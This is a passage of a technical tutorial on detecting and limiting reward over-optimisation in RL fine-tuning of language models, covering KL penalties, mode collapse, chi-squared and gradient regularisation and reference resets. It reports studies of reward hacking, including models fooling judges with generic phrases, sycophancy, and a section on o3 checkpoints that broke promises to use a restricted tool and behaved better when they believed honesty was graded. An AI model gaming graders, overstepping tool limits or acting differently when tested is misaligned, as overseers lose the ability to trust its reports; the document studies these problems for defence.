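The better β appears to be 0.03 at the lower learning rate and 0.1 at the higher one. The two best runs have almost the same divergence, so the useful result of the sweep is a divergence of about 20 nats, which either setting can reach. The first run trails by three points, which could be chance with 500 comparisons per run, and its smaller divergence makes it a reasonable choice.

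If quality falls as the divergence grows, the simplest fix is an earlier checkpoint or a larger β. If quality falls at a small divergence while the preferred responses lose probability, samples should show what the model generates instead. In that case, stricter filtering or a likelihood term is a better first step than a larger β. If the unwanted responses persist, the next option is to collect new comparisons.

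## Recognising an over-optimised reward during training

A developer has to notice when the reward stops tracking quality, whatever the KL coefficient. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained summarisers with PPO at a range of KL coefficients and asked people to compare their summaries with the dataset's own. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

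### Responses that grow, shrink or avoid answering

Length is the easiest symptom to measure. Reward models often give higher scores to longer text, so a policy trained on them can gain reward just by writing more. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

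In an extreme case, responses grew until most no longer contained an answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start to the 256-token limit. On 320 new questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

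Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward, provided that leaving out the answer doesn't change the features that earn reward. However, their prompt asked for the answer on the last line, so the token limit may have cut it off. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would show whether it had learned to abstain, but they left this for future work.

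A penalty for wrong answers gives the policy a more direct incentive to abstain. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 50%. If the reward for a wrong answer is −3, the threshold is 75%. Abstaining can be good behaviour on questions the model would probably get wrong, but it is a symptom of over-optimisation when the policy stops answering questions that the starting model got right.

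An average score can hide this change. Sahoo and Shenk tracked correctness on the same scale of 1, 0 and −1. On the 320 questions, their starting model would average about 0.10 and the trained model about 0.03, a small drop even though accuracy fell by 43 points. The share of responses that contain an answer therefore needs to be logged separately.

Responses can also become very short. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used GRPO to make models less likely to give in to a user's opinion. One of their rewards was for not contradicting an earlier answer, and vague responses rarely contradict anything. In runs without a minimum length, the policy converged on short, hedging answers. By step 400 the mean length was below 60 tokens, and the KL divergence had jumped to 0.74. If that figure is an average per token, as is common in GRPO logs, the total is roughly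 44 nats per response.

A judge model can cause a similar collapse if it rewards responses that contain no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each response with a known answer. The policy came to write only a generic opening phrase, which the judge kept marking correct. Response length fell below 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. Reading a few samples would have revealed the problem.

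### Gibberish, repetition and flattery

Gibberish is just as obvious to a reader, as in the aerospace slides about "enchanting architectural mosaics" from Fu and colleagues' training run on unshaped scores. Repetition is harder to spot across responses than within one. After training, the legal model's answers to 84 held-out questions contained 12 case names, five of which were "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed an automatic check of whether they looked like case names. Counting repeated phrases across a batch would have flagged the repetition, but only a case database could show which names were real.

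Flattery can go unnoticed in a casual reading because each response looks reasonable by itself. Mohsin and colleagues point out that human preference data systematically favour agreeable responses over accurate ones that challenge the annotator. To test for flattery, they ask the same question with and without a claim of authority from the user, keeping the evidence fixed. They also reverse the evidence to check that the model isn't just giving the same answer regardless.

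A flattery test that uses only factual questions, such as mathematics or physics, can miss the problem. On a measure of hedging and agreement with the user's stated opinion, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on factual questions but 0.21 on questions of opinion. These scores come from a finished model, so they don't show whether flattery grew during training, but a developer could check by running the same paired prompts on each checkpoint.

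### Hacking, instability and loss of diversity

A reward curve that climbs and then flattens or drops can have several causes. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward while quality falls. With numerical instability, updates become too large or too noisy, and the proxy reward usually falls along with everything else. Ordinary loss of diversity means the policy produces fewer kinds of response, though the typical response is as good as before or better.

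The KL penalty can itself destabilise training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied agents penalised for departing from a policy fitted to demonstrations. When the researchers kept that policy's average actions fixed but reduced its uncertainty towards zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and performance stalled or collapsed.

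These agents were not language models, but the arithmetic is similar. If the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the policy gives it 0.5, that token's log-ratio is 20 nats. A poor critic in PPO and rounding differences between the generating and training programs can also cause instability.

Hacking can also lead to instability if the policy discovers an exploit and changes so quickly that training breaks down, as in the process-reward run that collapsed within five gradient steps. In such cases, the log from just before the crash is more informative than the crash itself.

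### When the objective itself favours few answers

Loss of diversity often accompanies real improvement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training with verifiable rewards often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers success over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set half of the time. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 60%.

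GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often asks for this, so even perfect optimisation would produce it. Their argument starts from the odds between two responses at the reward-tilted optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

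Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy is exp(100) times as likely to produce the higher-scoring answer, which is more than 10⁴³. If the difference is only noise in the reward model, the optimal policy almost never produces the other good answer, for no valid reason.

When two answers have equal rewards, as correct answers do under a verifiable reward, the last term is zero and β doesn't affect the ratio of their probabilities. Dymetman used this to show that the optimal policy preserves the reference model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that it never adds any, so a correct answer that is 100 times less likely than another under the reference model stays 100 times less likely.

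If the rewards differ, two responses are equally likely at exactly one value of β:

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

The formula also gives the value of β at which a hacked response overtakes a good one. In the three-response example, the correct answer B and the confident wrong answer C had reference probabilities of 0.29 and 0.01 and proxy rewards of 1 and 2. They are equally likely at β = 1/log 29, or about 0.30, and C becomes more likely than B when β is smaller.

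GX-Chen and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the base model already favoured.

With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's proportions of 1s and 2s, so a policy that almost never outputs 2 has collapsed further than the theory predicts. Any run that settled on 2 moved against the base model's preference. Training must therefore contribute to the collapse, as it did in Dymetman's small experiments.

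Other papers attribute the collapse to different parts of the objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to reverse KL, which only weakly penalises a policy for ignoring some good answers, and approximates a forward KL within each group of responses. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this property of reverse KL matters mainly when a model is too simple to match its target, because a flexible model can match a varied target under either divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to reward maximisation itself and treats the KL penalty as opposing that pressure.

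*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with KL regularisation, every response the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. This prevents collapse only in the sense that no probability reaches zero. A response's probability could still fall to 10⁻⁴³, too low for it ever to appear in practice, so the proof doesn't rule out the collapse described in the other papers.

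GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all responses above a quality threshold are equally likely at the optimum. It takes the good response *z* that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good response *y* the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

With MARA, many runs on the number task produced nearly equal numbers of 1s and 2s. But the method raises the reward of rare, high-scoring responses, which is dangerous if the reward is wrong. In the three-response example with β = 1 and a threshold of 1, it would make C as likely as B and cut the mean gold reward from 0.46 to zero. MARA is therefore better suited to a reliable answer checker than to a learned reward model.

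### Measurements that separate the causes

The table lists the pattern to expect from each cause. The entries follow mostly from what each quantity measures, and real runs can differ from them. The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability ratio falls outside PPO's clipping range. Critic loss is the error in the critic's predictions, and the gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient.

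| Measurement | Reward hacking | Numerical instability | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Keeps rising | Drops or swings | Rises, then levels off |
| Held-out quality, one attempt | Falls | Falls with the proxy | Holds or improves |
| Success in many attempts | Falls | Falls | Stalls or falls |
| KL per response | Climbs or surges | Jumps within a few steps | Climbs, then levels off |
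| Entropy | No fixed pattern | Jumps or collapses | Falls steadily |
| Length | Drifts to an extreme | Erratic | Roughly stable |
| Clip fraction, critic loss, gradient norm | Mostly ordinary | Spike, often together | Steady or shrinking |

Held-out quality is the most important row, and it has to be measured by a judge that doesn't share the proxy's weaknesses. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that only looked expert, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

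A measure can also become less useful as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, a word-overlap score, matched human preferences on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model. For summaries from the models trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. This is a reason to check the judge against human preferences again on samples from late checkpoints.

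A low KL divergence doesn't rule out hacking. The legal run shows how little movement the decline can require:

| Step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33.3% |

If the logged KL is an average per token, the last value amounts to less than 2 nats per response, even at the length limit. The sample is small, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, but the decline continued over the rest of the run.

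A high KL divergence does not prove that something is wrong. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models on school mathematics and on science questions. On the science questions, Nemotron-4B had low entropy and a high KL divergence, yet it had the highest reward and accuracy. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model earned the highest reward, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model with low KL was the most accurate. Thresholds from one model are therefore a poor guide to another, and a change within a run is usually more informative than the absolute level.

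Logged metrics with similar names can also measure different things. The "completion clipped ratio" that Ghosh and colleagues plot is probably the share of responses cut off at the length limit, which is unrelated to PPO's clip fraction.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of variety because it describes the spread of next-token probabilities, so a policy can word the same answer in many ways and still have high entropy. *MIPS* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks where many action sequences lead to the same outcome. In its grid-world example with four rewarded regions, reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus still collapsed onto one of them. Sampling several responses per prompt and counting the distinct answers is a more direct check.

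### A worked training log

In a hypothetical PPO run on general assistant prompts, a learned reward model provides a proxy reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses. Every 100 steps, an independent judge compares the policy with the starting model on 500 new prompts, with a correction for length.

| Step | Proxy reward | Win rate | Mean length (tokens) | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
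|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 60% | 300 | 6 | 0.020 |
| **200 (keep)** | 1.5 | 65% | 330 | 15 | 0.045 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 66% | 400 | 26 | 0.065 |
| **400 (pause)** | 2.3 | 61% | 560 | 42 | 0.075 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 52% | 800 | 64 | 0.080 |
| 600 | −1.2 | 4% | 790 | 316 | 0.400 |

The proxy reward does not reveal the over-optimisation before step 600. It rises by exactly 0.4 in each interval from step 200 to step 500, while the win rate levels off and then falls by 14 points. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward would keep step 500, which is barely better than the starting model.

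The KL per token is also reassuring, because it rises by only 7% between steps 400 and 500. But the KL per response rises by 52% over those steps, mostly because the responses are longer. Response length is the clearest early warning here, growing by 40% between steps 300 and 400, just as the win rate starts to fall.

At step 400, the evidence of a decline isn't yet conclusive. With 500 prompts, the drop in win rate from 66% to 61% is about 1.6 standard errors, if the two results are independent. Pausing to score 2,000 prompts would make the same gap 3.3 standard errors. Reading a few dozen responses is quicker and might show that the extra 160 tokens are padding. If the decline is real, step 200 is the checkpoint to keep, because its win rate can't be distinguished from step 300's and its divergence is only a little over half as large.

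The optimiser's own measurements explain the crash at step 600:

| Step | Entropy (nats per token) | Clip fraction | Critic loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 3% | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 4% | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 2.90 | 31% | 2.40 | 14 |

All four metrics jump between steps 500 and 600, which indicates numerical instability. They hardly change between steps 300 and 500, so the win rate's fall during those steps has a different cause. The growing response length suggests reward hacking. Restarting from step 500 with a lower learning rate might prevent the crash, but the restarted run would begin with a policy that already exploits the reward.

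If the run had only been losing diversity, the win rate would have stayed near 66% and the length near 400 tokens while the entropy kept falling and samples for the same prompt grew more alike. Whether to stop training for that reason depends on the use. Lost diversity matters little for a calculator-like task, but a good deal for creative writing or for any system that generates many attempts and picks the best.

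### Effects beyond the task

Reward hacking can also change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the faulty reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as part of the evidence for this. In that study, training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike the training data. The suggested explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

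Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency reward-seeking and measure it directly. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they distinguish it from reward hacking. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped is hacking the reward, but it may be following a narrow habit without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour, so reward plots cannot be used to distinguish it from a model that pursues what its developers want.

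Their test therefore changes what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the model's developers or users prefer the opposite. The other set swaps the preferences. If *f* is the coding style, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party prefers it}$$

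Swapping the preferences matters because the documents might make a style more common just by mentioning it. The documents for both copies mention both styles, so this effect should largely cancel out.

They applied the test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps between other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

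Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It could therefore look better on an ordinary honesty test if it assumed that the test rewarded honesty.

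The evidence comes from only one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more salient in general. The results also don't describe the released o3, which had further training.

A separate comparison links reward-seeking more closely to hacking. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. On a coding-style test, this version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed much less, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

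Reading a model's reasoning catches only some reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to reveal it, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action the grader would reward in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training, because a model that has learned to satisfy its graders may also do well on later safety tests.

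## When a KL penalty does not stop reward hacking, and what else helps

In the legal-questions run described earlier, accuracy fell by a third while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A KL penalty discourages changes to the model's probabilities, but some harmful changes barely increase the penalty.

### A rare response with an enormous score

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and a flaw in the reward model gives it a score of 10,000. All other scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy comes to write this response once in a thousand attempts, the mean proxy reward rises by about 10. When one response goes from probability *q* to α and the others keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is

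$$\mathrm{KL} = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

The KL divergence is 0.006 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the same gain would take at least 50 nats by the square-root law. The gold reward hardly changes, because 999 of every 1,000 responses are as good as before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

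The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. Since each of those scores is at least *t*, this adds at least about *c* to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (*c*/*t*) log(1/P(score > *t*)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so this bound approaches zero as *t* increases. The table uses *c* = 10 and a tail of P(score > *t*) = *t*⁻³.

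| Threshold *t* | Reference probability above *t* | New probability | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.000001 | 15 | 0.00003 |

If the tail were exponential, with P(score > *t*) = e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm would equal *t* and the KL divergence would approach 10 nats as the threshold rose.

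The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training still has to find them. A one-in-a-million response has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million samples. Once it appears, adjusting β helps little. At the reward-tilted optimum, a score of 10,000 multiplies the response's odds by exp(10,000/β), so β must exceed 724 to keep its probability below one half. At that β, a one-point advantage raises a response's relative odds by only 0.14%, so the policy learns almost nothing else.

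Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring one a probability of 1% would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, but it would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats because the chat model almost never writes that sequence.

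Light tails alone don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward is unbounded and light-tailed, and the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of it, the gold reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall instead, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on response quality. In one of their examples, gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact, except that responses with gold rewards between −1 and 1 get added noise with a standard deviation of 2. About one sample in 800 is a mediocre response with a proxy score above 6, while only about one in a billion is an excellent response that scores that high. Selecting for very high proxy scores therefore returns mediocre responses.

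Bounding the reward, as PAR does, removes heavy tails, but it is a poor fit for tasks where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for a moderate one.

### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, the measure that χPO adds to DPO:

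$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

In the one-in-a-million example, the chi-squared divergence is 1.0, while the KL divergence is 0.006.

Their argument starts from the correlation κ between proxy and gold reward on the reference model's responses. If Δ is the change in a mean reward and σ is that reward's standard deviation under the reference model, then

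$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}} \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To see why, we can scale both rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is then κ times the gold reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − κ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the error's average by more than the square-root term, so any further gain in the proxy has to come from the gold reward.

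Suppose the hacked response has an average gold reward and the proxy is exact for all the others. The outlier raises the proxy's standard deviation to about 10 and lowers κ to about 0.1. The proxy gain and the square-root term are both 0.99, so the guaranteed improvement is zero, which matches the policy's actual improvement.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus σ_proxy √((1 − κ²)χ²), where σ_proxy is the proxy reward's standard deviation, κ is its correlation with the true reward, and χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. With a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the coefficient on √χ² is 0.6. The correlation is hard to estimate reliably. A developer who checked 10,000 reference responses would have a 99% chance of missing the outlier and concluding that the proxy was perfect.

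For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the states that the trained and reference policies reach, as well as their actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in both states and actions worked much better there than penalising changes in actions alone. The two penalties are equivalent when the model gives a single response to a prompt.

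### When the reference model already makes the mistake

An answer checker that accepts some wrong answers gives them the same reward as correct ones. The ratio of correct answers to accepted errors is therefore the same at the reward-tilted optimum as in the reference model. If the reference model is correct 30% of the time and makes an accepted error 10% of the time, correct answers outnumber accepted errors three to one at every β, and accuracy can't exceed 75%.

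Actual training can do better or worse than this optimum. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer.

In one version, each problem had a different wrong answer that was accepted as correct. Training then made hacking rarer, and wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%. This happened because all 64 problems updated the same weights. Each accepted wrong answer was wrong on the other 63 problems, and the updates from those problems lowered its probability everywhere.

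Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit. The share of hacks returned to its starting level of 13%, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The hacks alone would limit accuracy to 87%. The rest of the loss comes from answers that the checker rejects, which the model also keeps producing under a strong penalty.

When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, no problem's reward made that answer less likely, and GRPO raised the hack share by 66 percentage points. Staying close to the starting model would have been better in that case. The task is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models. But the results show that a KL penalty helps only if the starting model has a better mix of correct and hacked answers than training would reach without the penalty.

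Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make the general point that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. If *h* is the probability of an accepted error, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|h_{\pi} - h_{\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

If the reference model's hack rate is 5% and the policy's KL divergence from it is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the policy's hack rate to between 0% and 15%. At 2 nats, the inequality allows any rate from 0% to 100%.

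They also prove that a method that uses only the checker's verdicts can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Suppose the checker accepts two answers to a problem, but only one is correct. Swapping which one is correct would leave every reward and gradient unchanged, so an update that made the wrong answer less likely in one case would make the correct answer less likely in the other. Developers can get around this limit by using outside knowledge, such as knowing that a program shouldn't edit its own tests.

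### How much a penalty helps

Despite these limits, KL penalties often prevent serious damage when the reward is a learned model or a judge. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Unregularised training lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds under KL (0.27).

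In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which the next part explains. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked the answers with either a rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that was given the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded good formatting.

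| Reward and model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

With the judge, the KL penalty turned the larger model's near-total failure into a clear improvement. Policies that hacked the judge wrote excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With the rule, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and limited the smaller model's improvement. The researchers used β = 0.05 without tuning it for these tasks, so a better β might narrow the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularisation. The results for the larger model also have no repeated seeds.

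Another experiment tuned each method separately. Qwen2.5 models learned to follow general instructions from a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1 Nano then compared their responses with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. All the runs used early stopping, so here the penalty did more than early stopping alone, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment. However, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and also judged the results, so we can't use the win rates to detect mistakes in its judgement.

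### Gradient regularisation, step by step

Gradient regularisation rewards the policy for reaching a high score in a place where small changes to its weights would not change the score much. If *J* is the mean proxy reward and φ stands for the weights, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the regularisation. An exact gradient of the added term would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it:

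1. Sample and score a batch of responses, and compute the usual gradient *g*.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance backwards, to φ − ε*g*, with ε = 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient *g*′ at this point, using the same responses.
4. Restore the original weights and update them in the direction *g* + γ(*g*′ − *g*)/ε.

For example, a policy might have a single weight, with a reward slope of 1.00 at the current point and 0.99 at a point 0.001 behind it. The reward is getting steeper, so with γ = 0.01 the update is 1.00 + 0.01 × (−0.01/0.001) = 0.90, which is 10% smaller than usual. The method therefore slows the policy when it starts to climb a steep peak in the reward, which may be an exploit.

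The method needs no reference model. In one set of runs on math problems, it increased the time per update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so it barely slowed training.

Ackermann and colleagues connect flatness to reward accuracy. Penalising the gradient favours flat peaks, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Under some assumptions, this flatness implies that similar responses usually get similar proxy scores. If the gold reward also changes gradually between similar responses, a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error.

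They quantify the last step. Suppose similar responses can differ by at most *m* in gold reward, and a share *P* of the pairs that the policy samples are similar but differ by more than *K* in proxy score. If *K* is greater than *m*, the reward model's average loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2 P$$

With *K* = 3, *m* = 0.5 and *P* = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022.

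The proof's assumptions fit language models poorly. It treats responses as points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, but text is made of discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of similarity under which the gold reward changes gradually, but in mathematics, changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong.

Gradient regularisation has no effect when the proxy is wrong but flat, as when a checker accepts everything and the gradient is zero. In a small simulated choice task, Moya and colleagues found that hacking still increased under gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could steer the policy towards regions where the proxy is flat but wrong, though they didn't observe this.

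In their judge experiment, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. A rising gradient norm is therefore not always a sign of numerical instability.

### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues first studied a less direct way to reach flat regions by replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) traces these reference resets to ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs. Its developers found that the KL divergence from a fixed reference eventually dominated the objective and stalled learning. ProRL therefore replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser's running averages.

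On paper, resetting the reference looks the same as lowering β. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the current probabilities by exp(*r*/β) and rescales them. After *i* rounds,

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{i\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single round with the original reference model and a coefficient of β/*i*. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.25, where the mean gold reward had fallen to −0.30. If every round reached its optimum, resets would eventually cause over-optimisation.

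The experiments turned out differently. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold reward model preferred a trained model's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
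| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β did as well as resetting the reference. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/*i* in round *i* also did worse, although it has the same optimum as resetting in every round. After 1,200 steps, β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without them gave similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

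The researchers attribute the difference to the path training takes. At the start of each round, the gradient norm jumps and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient norm falls, the policy settles in a flatter region, and the reward model ranks the policy's new responses more accurately. The next round starts in that region, and its KL penalty keeps the policy nearby. Lowering β while keeping the original reference does not hold the policy there.

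If this explanation is right, it should help to continue each round past the point where the reward levels off. Longer rounds did give better results but required more computation, so most runs used 200 steps per round.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a different reason to combine resets with a strong penalty. The penalty keeps each round's target close to its starting point, which makes the problem easier for gradient steps to solve. It also helps prevent coverage collapse, in which the policy almost stops producing responses it needs to learn from, and training stalls. Both benefits concern how well training optimises the given reward, so they do not protect against errors in the reward itself.

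Resets helped less in the general-instruction experiment, where they performed about as well as an ordinary KL penalty on the two smaller models and slightly worse on the largest. If hacking has already begun, a reset also makes the hacking policy the new reference. Resetting to an earlier checkpoint may only delay the decline, as Huang and colleagues found.

### Correcting the reward

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses addresses the error directly. Ackermann and colleagues mention this as an established but costly alternative to a KL penalty.

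Fresh responses are useful because they contain the mistakes the policy has learned to exploit. In the three-response example, the reference model writes the confident wrong answer C only 1% of the time, so about six of 1,000 random pairs of its responses contain both C and the correct answer B. At β = 0.5, the policy writes C 16% of the time, and about 200 of 1,000 pairs contain both.

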